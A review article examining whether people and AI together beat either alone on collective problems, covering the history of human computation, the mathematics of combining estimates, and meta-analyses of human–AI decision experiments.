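# Whether people and AI together outperform either alone on collective problems

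## The claim and how it can be tested

A collective problem is one that many people share or whose outcome depends on many people. Forecasting an epidemic, finding a drug, managing a fishery and settling a border dispute are all collective problems, and people often handle them badly. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have proposed that people would do better in partnership with computers. The research that grew out of this idea has several names, including human computation, hybrid intelligence and human–AI teaming. Much of it rests on the claim that people and artificial intelligence (AI) together can do better than either alone.

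*AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024), a review of the field, states the claim in its strong form. It says that current societal challenges exceed the capacity of humans "either alone or collectively", and that humans and AI together can surpass the collective intelligence of either. The first assertion could be true and the second false if AI does not supply what people lack, or if it supplies so much that people add nothing.

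### Michelucci and Dickinson's proposal

The claim drew wide press coverage in January 2016, when the journal *Science* published an article by Pietro Michelucci, director of the Human Computation Institute, and Janis Dickinson, director of citizen science at the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. In human computation, people perform the steps in a computer system that software cannot. Most projects at the time gave people "microtasks" and merged the results. Live Science's *Computers Plus Crowds Could Tackle World's Toughest Problems* gives the example of reCAPTCHA, a test in which about 100 million people a day typed distorted words to prove they were human, which helped transcribe 13 million old newspaper articles.

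Michelucci and Dickinson thought microtasks were inadequate for "wicked" problems, a term from planning theory for problems with no agreed definition and no objectively best solution. Their examples were climate change, disease and geopolitical conflict. They wrote in the article that such problems "involve multiple, interacting systems, and have nonobvious secondary effects", a passage that The Christian Science Monitor quotes in *Can humans and machines work together to tackle 'wicked' challenges?* For instance, financial aid after a natural disaster can contribute to corruption that obstructs the relief effort.

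Their remedy began with a computer simulation of all the systems that bear on a problem. Michelucci compared it to the city-building game SimCity, "but a thousand times more detailed", with live data from sensors. People would supply the rest of the content. Doctors would enter diagnostic methods, mechanics would explain how a piston works, and farmers would report local pests. Victoria Turk reports in *'Human Computation' Could Save the World Without the Risks of AI* that he called it a "dynamic Wikipedia" and gave the example of a simulated engine in which visitors could test new fuel mixtures.

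A procedure for producing ideas would run alongside the simulation. As Michelucci described it to Live Science, a hundred people propose ways to divide "halt climate change" into two classes, such as biological and physical solutions. The computer sends each proposal to a hundred others, who rate it on several dimensions. Another hundred people then divide the ideas further or suggest something specific, such as painting roofs white to reflect sunlight. Experts can explain difficult points in plain English at any stage.

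Michelucci wanted to use the human strengths of abstraction, complex pattern recognition, imagination and creativity. In TechNewsWorld's *Human Computation May Be Key to Solving World's Wicked Problems*, he said that people playing chess consider only the moves that make sense, while a computer wastes most of its time on moves that will not succeed. But chess programs had been beating the best human players for years by then, so a wasteful search can still win if it is fast enough.

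He and Dickinson were mostly concerned with failings of knowledge and organisation. The relevant knowledge is spread across thousands or millions of people, nobody understands how the parts of a wicked problem interact, and people willing to cooperate cannot see what others contribute. They also considered bad faith, in the form of corruption and the risk of misuse, such as systems designed to spread disinformation or incite panic. Their proposal did not depend on the harsher view, held by some philosophers, that humans are morally unfit for global problems.

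They preferred this to autonomous AI for two reasons. First, building people into the system would deliver now what AI might deliver only in the distant future. Michelucci called this "cheating at artificial intelligence". Second, people who take part in a system and have a stake in it can keep control of its goals.

The argument from time has weakened. *A U.S. Research Roadmap for Human Computation* (2015) counted the language-learning service Duolingo among the field's successes. Duolingo's millions of users translated real texts as they studied. In 2024, Cui and Yasseri listed translation among the tasks that existing AI performs. The argument from control does not depend on the date, but it is not about performance, since a system under human control may be worth having even if it solves fewer problems.

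### Earlier and later versions

The idea of a partnership is much older than the 2016 article. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding data, converting it and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate.

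Licklider claimed only that the partnership would outperform "man alone". He conceded that machines might eventually surpass the human brain in most of its functions, but argued that a "fairly long interim" of joint work would come first. One estimate from the time left about fifteen years for using the partnership, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He thought less of "humanly extended machines", in which designers automate all they can and leave the rest to people, and he did not regard them as partnerships. Michelucci's account of human computation, in which the programmer gives a person whatever is hard for the computer, is fairly close to this arrangement.

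Engelbart's (1962) starting point in *Augmenting Human Intellect* was that the complexity of human problems was growing even faster than population and production. He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, understand it and derive solutions. He listed four means of doing so: artefacts (which include computers), language, methods of work and training. He therefore wanted to improve the trained person together with all these means, and a better computer was only one way to do that. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Vision for Humanity* maintains that technology was not the main focus of his research, although he is famous for the computer mouse.

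A current statement comes from Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. They organise the partnership around three functions that any group must perform, namely reasoning, memory and attention, and add a layer of governance that decides who does what:

- In reasoning, the AI system tracks goals, exposes assumptions and flags inconsistencies. People supply context and moral judgement.
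- In memory, it stores and retrieves past decisions and records who knows what. People check the sources and add know-how that nobody has written down.
- In attention, it scans large streams of data without tiring, and people deal with ambiguous or novel cases.
- In governance, people design the division of labour and the AI system keeps the procedure running consistently.

Anita Williams Woolley, a co-author, says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration* that AI should expand "what people can notice, remember, and reason through", while people provide context, judgement and accountability.

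The framework is a set of design principles with supporting studies, and its authors acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes. They expect the best results in classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty, where people and AI make different errors. These tasks are much narrower than the problems Michelucci and Dickinson hoped to solve.

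Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Unlike earlier software, they can take part in a group's discussion. Gonzalez and colleagues mention summarising a debate, pointing out conflicting goals and playing devil's advocate. LLMs can also present false or outdated information with confidence.

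A human in the loop is a person who reviews, approves or can override what an AI system recommends or does. In lending, for example, a system might score every application while loan officers decide the borderline cases. The phrase describes the person's authority and doesn't imply that their involvement improves the decisions. Licklider's humanly extended machines also involved people.

### Four kinds of collective problem

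Climate change is several problems at once. Scientists have to estimate how fast the sea will rise. Engineers have to find cheaper ways to cut emissions. Countries have to give up emissions that each of them profits from, and people who disagree about what is fair have to settle on a policy. Success has to be measured differently across these tasks, and "AI alone" does not mean the same thing in each.

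**Judging facts** includes making diagnoses and forecasts and ruling on disputed statements. Better means more correct answers, or probabilities closer to what then happened. AI alone means the system's unedited answer to the same question. The comparison is clean, but researchers do not always make it. TechNewsWorld reports that, for a smartphone app called Malaria Spot, researchers found 23 diagnoses by members of the public to be as accurate as one by a certified pathologist. This compares a crowd with an expert, so testing the claim would also require the score of a program working unaided on the same cases.

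**Searching for solutions.** In these problems, nobody has the answer at the start, though people can often recognise a good one. "Better" means a better solution within the same time or budget, and "AI alone" means a program that generates, tests and chooses among candidates. Players of Foldit, a game in which the public manipulates models of proteins, took ten days to reach an HIV-related finding that researchers had failed to reach in 15 years. This result was again compared with the record of human experts. One success also doesn't show how many similar efforts failed.

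**Cooperating over shared goods.** A fishery is the standard example of a common-pool resource, which anyone in a group can use and overuse destroys. Each fisher gains by catching more, but if they all do so, the stock collapses. The fishers may already know what would serve the group, so their problem is not necessarily a lack of accurate knowledge. A better outcome means a larger total catch over the years, a stock that survives and a division that the fishers can accept, and these aims may conflict.

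"AI alone" is ambiguous in this case. Researchers can let AI agents fish in place of people, but then they learn how the agents treat one another. Or they can let an AI system set the quotas, but then the result depends on whether people obey. AI may also have a more modest role. *The potential and challenges of AI for collective intelligence* (2025) distinguishes AI that contributes directly to a solution from AI that helps people coordinate. Dickinson suggested something like the latter, which would show people where they stand as cooperators so that reputation and reciprocity could influence their behavior. Because this kind of AI can't achieve anything without people, it is more useful to compare people who use it with people who coordinate by other means, such as meetings or a fisheries inspector.

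**Settling disagreements.** When people disagree over values or interests, there is often no correct answer, so a settlement has to be judged by whether the people involved accept it, whether those who lost the argument believe they had a fair hearing, and whether the agreement lasts. "AI alone" would mean a system that decides the dispute and imposes its decision. An imposed settlement may inflame a dispute that the same terms could have ended if both parties had agreed to them.

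In the last two kinds, people are part of the problem, and their consent may be part of the solution. If a test counts consent as part of a good outcome, AI alone fails by definition and the combination wins without any evidence. One way to avoid this is to put several proposals to the same people, some written by people, some by an AI system and some by both together, and compare how well each proposal fares. Consent is then part of every condition, so the comparison shows the effect of who drafted the proposals.

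Gonzalez and colleagues hold that people must sign off on consequential decisions because an AI system cannot bear responsibility. They may well be right, but this is a principle about who should answer for harm, so measuring accuracy cannot confirm or refute it.

### Synergy and augmentation

Augmentation means that people and AI together do better than the people alone. Synergy, which some papers call complementarity, means that they do better than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever is stronger.

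Suppose a group of people must decide whether each of 100 statements is true or false. The group gets 70 right on its own, and an AI system gets 85 right on its own. The group then sees the system's verdicts and may overrule them. It overrules 12, correcting 4 errors and introducing 8 new ones, so the joint score is 85 + 4 − 8 = 81. With 8 corrections and 4 new errors, the score would be 89.

| Arrangement | Correct out of 100 | Augmentation | Synergy |
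|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 70 | – | – |
| AI alone | 85 | – | – |
| Together, 4 corrections and 8 new errors | 81 | Yes | No |
| Together, 8 corrections and 4 new errors | 89 | Yes | Yes |

If a group scores 70 alone and 81 with AI advice, the advice has helped, but the group would have scored 85 by accepting every AI verdict unread. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies AI advice improved people's decisions chiefly because the AI was more accurate than the people to begin with. Ethical and legal considerations aside, such a result gives no reason to involve a person. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore compares combinations with the best of humans or AI alone. By that test there is no synergy on average, as *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI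 synergy* reports, although the average covers a wide range of experiments.

Augmentation is still worth measuring because the law sometimes requires a judge or a doctor to make the decision. AI alone is not an option in those cases, so the useful test is whether that person decides better with the system than without it. Evidence of augmentation cannot establish the strong claim, however, because that claim is about synergy.

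Experimenters need to choose the people-only baseline as carefully as the AI-only one. Human groups can outperform their best member, so if an experiment compares an AI-assisted group with one unaided person, the gains may come from the group rather than the AI. A fair comparison is with a group of the same size working without AI, with the same time and a sensible way of reaching a decision.

Accuracy on one occasion is also a limited measure. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) recommends reporting whether a gain lasts when developers update the system, whether the test task is valid and whether the arrangement supports people's own competence. It also recommends that researchers aim for "efficient" complementarity, which takes into account how much monitoring a gain requires. In the example above, a group of people had to examine 100 verdicts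 to get four more correct answers than the AI alone.

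## Mathematical conditions for a combination to beat its better member

Suppose a person and an AI system each estimate a number, such as next month's flu cases, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The AI's errors have a standard deviation (spread) of a, and the person's have a standard deviation of h, which is at least as large as a. The correlation between their errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

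### Averaging two estimates

Give the person's estimate a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w. The variance of the combined error, which is its spread squared, is then

w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight on the person that makes this variance smallest:

w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

Bates and Granger proposed this method for pairs of forecasts in 1969, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it is positive unless they are always equal. The person's weight is therefore positive only if a² > r·a·h, that is, if r < a/h.

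Suppose the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the person's have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.2. A plain average has an error variance of 1.45, which is worse than the AI's 1. With the best weights, about 0.14 on the person and 0.86 on the AI, the variance falls to about 0.91. If the correlation is 0.5 and the person is just as accurate, the best weight on their estimate is zero, so it adds nothing to the AI's.

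The next table keeps the person's spread at 2 and the correlation at 0.2 while the AI improves.

| AI's spread | AI's error variance | Best weight on the person | Variance of the best combination | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.249 | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | None |

A person's useful weight shrinks as the AI improves, unless the person's errors stay different from the AI's. If the two sets of errors were uncorrelated, the person working with an AI of spread 0.5 would have a weight of about 0.06 and would cut the variance by 6 per cent.

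When r is larger than a/h, the best weight on the person's estimate is negative, so the formula moves the answer away from that estimate. This can reduce the error because the person then tends to make larger versions of the AI's mistakes. Relying on this is risky, however. *Forecast combinations* describes comparisons in which regression weights that could not fall below zero did better than other regression weights.

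The values of a, h and r have to be estimated from past cases with known answers, and *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) warns that sampling error distorts the weights in small samples. *Forecast combinations* reports that forecasters have often done better by ignoring correlations than by estimating them. But ignoring them can make the combination worse than its better member. In the example with spreads of 1 and 2, ignoring the correlation puts a weight of 0.2 on the person. The combination's variance is then 0.93 if the true correlation is 0.2, but 1.12 if it is 0.5, compared with 1 for the AI alone.

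### Choosing between two answers

An average of two estimates can beat both on a single case, because a guess that is too high can offset one that is too low. A method that chooses between two answers fails whenever both are wrong, as when a person and an AI system both call a false statement true. Its highest possible accuracy is therefore one minus the share of cases that the person and the AI both get wrong. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves more generally that a procedure that only selects among existing answers can never beat the best of them on any case.

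In the earlier example, a group judges 70 of 100 statements correctly and an AI system judges 85 correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4.5 statements, so the ceiling is about 95.5. If the AI errs only where the group also errs, the ceiling is 85 and the group can't add anything.

Reaching the ceiling requires knowing who is right in every disagreement. If their errors were independent, the group and the AI would disagree on 36 statements, and the AI would be right on about 25 of them, so the group would need good grounds for overruling it.

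*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) states the condition for a setting in which the AI is more accurate than the person and any answer they agree on becomes the final decision. The combination then outperforms the AI alone exactly when the person is right in more than half of the cases where their view prevails over the AI's.

They applied their framework to seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. In one, radiologists read knee MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system. The radiologists were right in 76 per cent of 1,548 judgements before they saw the advice, and the simulated system was right in 80 per cent. Both were wrong in 83 judgements, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored about 95 per cent. The radiologists'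 final decisions scored 77 per cent. They switched in only 46 of the 284 cases where they had been wrong and the advice was right.

Three of the seven studies showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians in each of these four studies kept a wrong answer against correct advice at least five times as often as they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. This is underreliance, meaning that people reject an AI system's output when it is right. It suggests a different explanation from the "dominance trap" Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it.

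### How much shared error is too much

For right-or-wrong answers, error correlation measures how much two parties err on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, tried to work out how high this correlation can be before a combination can no longer beat its better member. They used signal detection theory, which treats a judgement as a noisy internal signal compared with a cut-off. Confidence is high when the signal is far from the cut-off. Their results cover any rule that combines two answers based on the answers and the confidence attached to each.

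They claim that a rule of this kind can beat the better party only if the correlation between the two parties' errors is below a threshold. For two equally accurate parties who do little better than chance, the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. As their errors become more alike, the parties disagree mostly when both are unsure, so their confidence gives little indication of who is right.

Guo and colleagues tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition program. Predicted and observed team accuracy correlated at 0.94, and at 0.91 in a smaller dataset. The 2,153 pairs below the threshold were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than their better member. The 1,847 pairs at or above it gained 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

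Gains also depended on metacognition, which here means the ability to be confident when right and doubtful when wrong. Pairs whose members were similar in this ability gained an average of 2.1 points, while those whose members differed most gained 5.8.

The exact threshold is less convincing than the data. Guo and colleagues say that two parties who are each 80 per cent accurate need an error correlation below 0.8, and that nearly perfect parties need one close to zero. These statements imply opposite trends, and the formula supports neither. For two parties of equal accuracy p, it reduces to p²/(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but 3.2 when p is 0.8, well above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Guo and colleagues do restrict the formula to accuracy near chance, and they leave the full derivations to an extended version.

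The averaging result also casts doubt on the impossibility claim. When two estimators are equally accurate, a/h is 1, so combining them helps at any correlation below 1. The same is true of two equally good yes-or-no judges if their internal signals follow a joint normal distribution and their confidence reveals the strength of those signals. The data therefore support the weaker conclusion that pairs gain less when their errors overlap more.

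Guo and colleagues suggest that most human–AI pairs exceed the threshold, which would explain why synergy is rare in experiments. But in their main dataset, more than half the pairs were below it.

### Confidence without a track record

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whoever is more confident is not a reliable way to settle disagreements, even if both parties are calibrated. Calibration means, for example, that of all the cases to which a party gives a probability of 90 per cent, 90 per cent turn out positive.

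A small example shows why. A doctor and an AI system each give the probability that a patient has a disease.

| Number of patients | Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives a probability of 0.9 to ten patients, nine of whom have the disease, and 0.2 to five patients, one of whom has it. The same holds for the AI. Each classifies 13 of the 15 patients correctly. But following whichever is more confident gives only 12 correct answers, because the more confident one is wrong in both disagreements. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55 in those two cases, so it misclassifies the same two patients.

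Peng and colleagues show that almost any fixed rule for turning the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no can do worse than the least accurate party. A rule guaranteed never to do so must in effect always defer to the same party. The one exception is when a party is completely certain. A calibrated party who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 is always right, so they can safely override the other. A person's only task could therefore be to correct an AI system's obvious mistakes. A probability of 0.95 would not be enough, because the person may be right much less than 95% of the time when the AI disagrees.

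The theorem shows that some set of cases exists on which averaging would fail, so success cannot be guaranteed. It does not imply that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this limit. The first is independence between the parties' predictions, which nobody can generally ensure for a person and an AI system. The second is data on how the two behave together. In the example, a record of past disagreements would show that the disease is absent when the two disagree, and a rule based on this would classify 14 of the 15 patients correctly.

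### Differences between kinds of case

Such records are useful if each party is better at some kinds of case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) works out how large these differences have to be for the combination to beat its better member. In its example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 and are wrong by 0.75 grades on average, while an algorithm is wrong by 0.5. Half the patients are type A and half are type B. When doctors use the algorithm, their own judgement has a weight of 0.25 for type A and 0.75 for type B.

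| Average error in grades | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smaller differences:** type A | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Type B | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Both types | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| **Larger differences:** type A | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type B | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Both types | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctors rely on the algorithm in the same sensible way in both scenarios, but only the larger differences produce synergy. In general, synergy requires the weight on the person to vary with the person's relative advantage. The covariance between the two must exceed the algorithm's overall lead multiplied by the person's average weight. Here the lead is 0.25 and the average weight is 0.5, so the covariance must exceed 0.125. It is 0.1 in the scenario with smaller differences and 0.175 in the one with larger differences.

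Synergy is therefore impossible in this model if one party is at least as good on every type of case, or if the person's weight is the same everywhere. Donahue and colleagues assume that within each type the combined error lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's, which rules out the cancelling of high and low guesses. The averaging example allowed this cancelling, which is why a fixed weight of 0.14 produced a gain there. Their result fits decisions in which people mostly choose whom to follow, but it is too pessimistic for numerical estimates.

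When a combination achieves synergy in this model, at least one type of case must gain nothing, or get worse, compared with the person working alone. With the larger differences, the error for type B patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46. If the types correspond to social groups, the average may improve while results for one group get worse.

### Several people and several AI systems

Adding people can increase the human contribution. Suppose ten people's errors each have a spread of 2, a correlation of 0.2 with the errors of an AI system whose spread is 1, and a correlation of 0.3 with one another. The variance of the people's average is 1.48, compared with 4 for one person. When that average is combined with the AI's estimate, its best weight is 0.36, and the combination has a variance of 0.79, compared with 0.91 when only one person is included. Even an unlimited number of such people would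 reduce this variance only to about 0.74, because the errors they share do not average out.

Adding more people doesn't help if the correlation between each person's errors and the AI's has reached a/h. Averaging removes errors that people don't share with one another, but not errors they share with the AI. In this example, the best weight on the group is zero at a correlation of 0.5, however large the group is. Running the same AI system many times has a similar limit if the runs repeat the same mistakes.

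Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is more accurate than a single voter if the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. The theorem applies to equally good voters, so it does not guarantee that a majority will beat a much better member. If an AI system is right 85 per cent of the time and two independent people are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 84.7 per cent of the time. With four such people instead of two, the majority is right about 88 per cent of the time.

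Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compared pairs of people, pairs of programs and mixed pairs at classifying distorted images. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 in mixed pairs and about 0.7 in pairs of people or programs, so a program that was less accurate than a person could still be a better partner than another person. But mixed pairs beat both other kinds only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy differences, and that range still had limits when the model assumed no correlation between people and programs.

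These programs were image classifiers from the 2010s, and the correlations may be different for current systems. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to LLMs and estimates the correlation from data. Estimating correlations becomes harder with more members, since ten people and one AI system have 55 pairwise correlations. This is one reason simple rules are often competitive with supposedly optimal weights.

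The order of work can matter too. Suppose an expert, an assistant and an AI system combine their estimates two at a time, always with equal weights. Whichever estimate is added last gets half the total weight, and the other two get a quarter each. Ferrario shows that different orders can give the same result if the weights at each step are adjusted, but an organisation that always uses equal weights lets the order determine the final weights instead of choosing them deliberately.

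### What the models leave out

All these models take the initial answers as given, but in a discussion, people and AI may reach an answer that neither had at the start. A doctor may know that a patient has recently travelled to a region where, according to information the AI system has, a rare infection occurs. Each could give the wrong diagnosis alone, but they could find the right one by combining what they have. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of exchange from their limits.

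People sometimes reconsider even without a conversation. In a study of spinal X-rays that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the clinicians and the AI system were both wrong at first in 14 cases, and the clinicians' final answer was right in 10 of them. But in 16 cases where both were right at first, the clinicians' final answer was wrong. Reconsidering removes the selection ceiling but does not ensure an improvement. Discussion may also make errors more alike, which would reduce the value of a second opinion.

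The models also leave out division of labour. They mostly assume that both parties answer the same question, but *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites research suggesting that human groups often gain by dividing work according to their members' strengths. If an AI system proposes thousands of molecules and chemists test twenty of them, the two parties have done different jobs, so there is no correlation between their errors to measure.

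The formulas also omit the cost of paying the person. In the first table, when the AI's spread is 0.5, adding the person's answer reduces the variance by 0.3 per cent. This is synergy by definition, but so small a gain would rarely justify the cost.

Problems without a correct answer pose a more basic difficulty, because every formula measures error as a distance from the truth. People's acceptance of a proposal can be used in place of truth, but they may accept it because they helped to write it. Donahue and colleagues acknowledge that the process of reaching a prediction may matter more than the prediction itself.

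Ferrario, Facchini and Durán take these doubts further in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. They make four criticisms of complementarity, their term for synergy, as a measure of success:

- It has little theoretical basis, and existing accounts do not explain how people and AI reconcile their answers.
- Researchers can calculate it only after the correct answers are known, so it cannot tell anyone whom to trust at the time of a decision.
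- It is relative. A very poor team passes if its members are even worse alone, and a good average can hide high error rates for some groups.
- It ignores the size of the gain and the effort needed to obtain it.

They would keep the measure, but treat past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, by which they mean that it usually gives adequate results for the task. Other evidence includes whether developers tested the system under the conditions in which it is used and whether the institution monitors errors. The aim is to help a patient or regulator decide whether to accept the team's output.

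On this view, synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI system never made a mistake, no team could beat it, but a team that always followed it would be perfectly reliable. The proposal is a better guide for the patient, who needs a sound diagnosis whether or not the doctor and the AI outperformed each other. It is less precise, because Ferrario, Facchini and Durán hold that the importance of each kind of evidence depends on the context and give no general formula for weighing them. It also still requires correct answers against which to check a record of reliability.

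## Experiments with one person and one AI system

In a typical experiment on human–AI decisions, a person works through a series of cases, sees an AI system's answer to each and then gives a final answer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) brought together the experiments that also reported how people and the system each did alone.

### Results across 106 experiments

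Vaccaro and colleagues registered their plan in advance, searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they found. These contained 106 experiments, many with several conditions, which gave 370 effect sizes. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

The experiments measured different things, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

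| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: together against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy: together against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

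AI advice usually helped people, but on the measures the researchers chose, the stronger party alone did better on average than the two together. The synergy estimate stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single effect size, experiment or paper is left out. Statistical tests gave no sign that studies with unfavourable synergy results had gone unpublished. They did suggest such a bias for augmentation, so the estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

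Synergy varied widely around the average. Sampling error explains only about 2 per cent of this variation, and the rest reflects real differences between the experiments. One difference is whether people choose from a fixed set of options (decision tasks) or produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image (creation tasks). Synergy was significantly higher in creation tasks, but they supplied only 34 effect sizes and their own average was compatible with zero.

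Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that human–AI combinations do better on creation tasks because these mix inspiration with routine work, which an AI system can take over. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the system each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, although this division of labour is central to most proposals for human–AI partnership, including Michelucci and Dickinson's. The average synergy in those three was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether synergy was positive or negative.

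Two popular design features, having the system explain its answers and having it state its confidence, made no detectable difference to how well people did relative to the baseline.

### Why it matters who is better alone

The largest difference in the table is between cases where people did better alone and cases where the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that varied the task but kept the interface, the participant pool and the AI system's accuracy the same. The last column below is the selection ceiling for independent errors.

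| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Selection ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

On the bird task, the person and the AI together scored 9 percentage points above the better of the two alone, where the ceiling was 14 points above. On the hotel review task, they scored 4 points below the AI alone.

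The same assumption of independent errors gives a rough estimate of how well people chose between conflicting answers. They would disagree with the AI on about 48 per cent of the reviews and 36 per cent of the birds. To reach the joint scores, they would have to be right in about 60 per cent of the disagreements over reviews and 86 per cent of those over birds. Always following the AI would have been right in 69 per cent of the disagreements over reviews. A person who judges 55 per cent of reviews correctly does little better than chance, so their own impression is a poor reason to overrule the AI.

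Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. This is plausible, but the data also fit an explanation based on who made the final decision. People made it in more than 95 per cent of the systems, so when the AI was better at the task, the weaker party usually decided. To separate the effect of skill from that of authority, an experiment would have to let the AI make the final decision in some conditions.

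Under either explanation, the strong claim becomes harder to support as AI improves. Each time a system overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the group where combinations gained to the group where they lost, unless people and AI also change how they work together.

### Overreliance and underreliance

People can rely too much on AI advice, accepting it when it is wrong, or too little, rejecting it when it is right. Vaccaro and colleagues describe overreliance in people who treat a suggestion as a strong guideline and stop looking for other information. Underreliance can come from a general dislike of automation.

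Underreliance and overreliance can each prevent synergy, but they affect the score differently. If a person with the AI's help does worse than the AI alone on questions with right and wrong answers, the person must have replaced more of its right answers than its wrong ones, so underreliance is part of the explanation. This happened with the hotel reviews. If people alone do better than the AI but get worse when they see its advice, they must have adopted more of its errors than its corrections, which is overreliance.

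The same person can rely on the system too much in some cases and too little in others. A general warning to trust the system less may reduce overreliance, but it will probably increase underreliance. To achieve synergy, people need some way to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Feedback and explanations

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to acquire that skill. They re-examined all 74 papers and recorded what participants could learn during the task. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told participants the correct answers. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback, although these conditions supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

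| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A 95 per cent credible interval is the range in which the true value lies with 95 per cent probability, given the statistical model. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with zero, so the reanalysis does not show that feedback leads to synergy. The evidence is stronger that feedback made a difference when the AI gave explanations. Berger and colleagues estimate that difference at 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no detectable difference when the AI gave no explanations.

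They suggest that an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right. Once people see the correct answers, they can learn which kinds of explanation to believe. This would also account for Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that explanations made no difference on average.

None of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways. For instance, they may have used easier tasks or recruited more skilled people. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, and the direction of the results held. But this cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. The 24 effect sizes with both explanations and feedback also come from ten papers at most. Berger and colleagues call their reanalysis "by no means definitive",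 which describes it more fairly than their title does.

In three studies with data on each case, participants learned to agree more with an AI system that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals about its performance. This learning corrects underreliance and raises the joint score towards the AI's. To exceed the AI's score, people would also have to learn where the AI fails.

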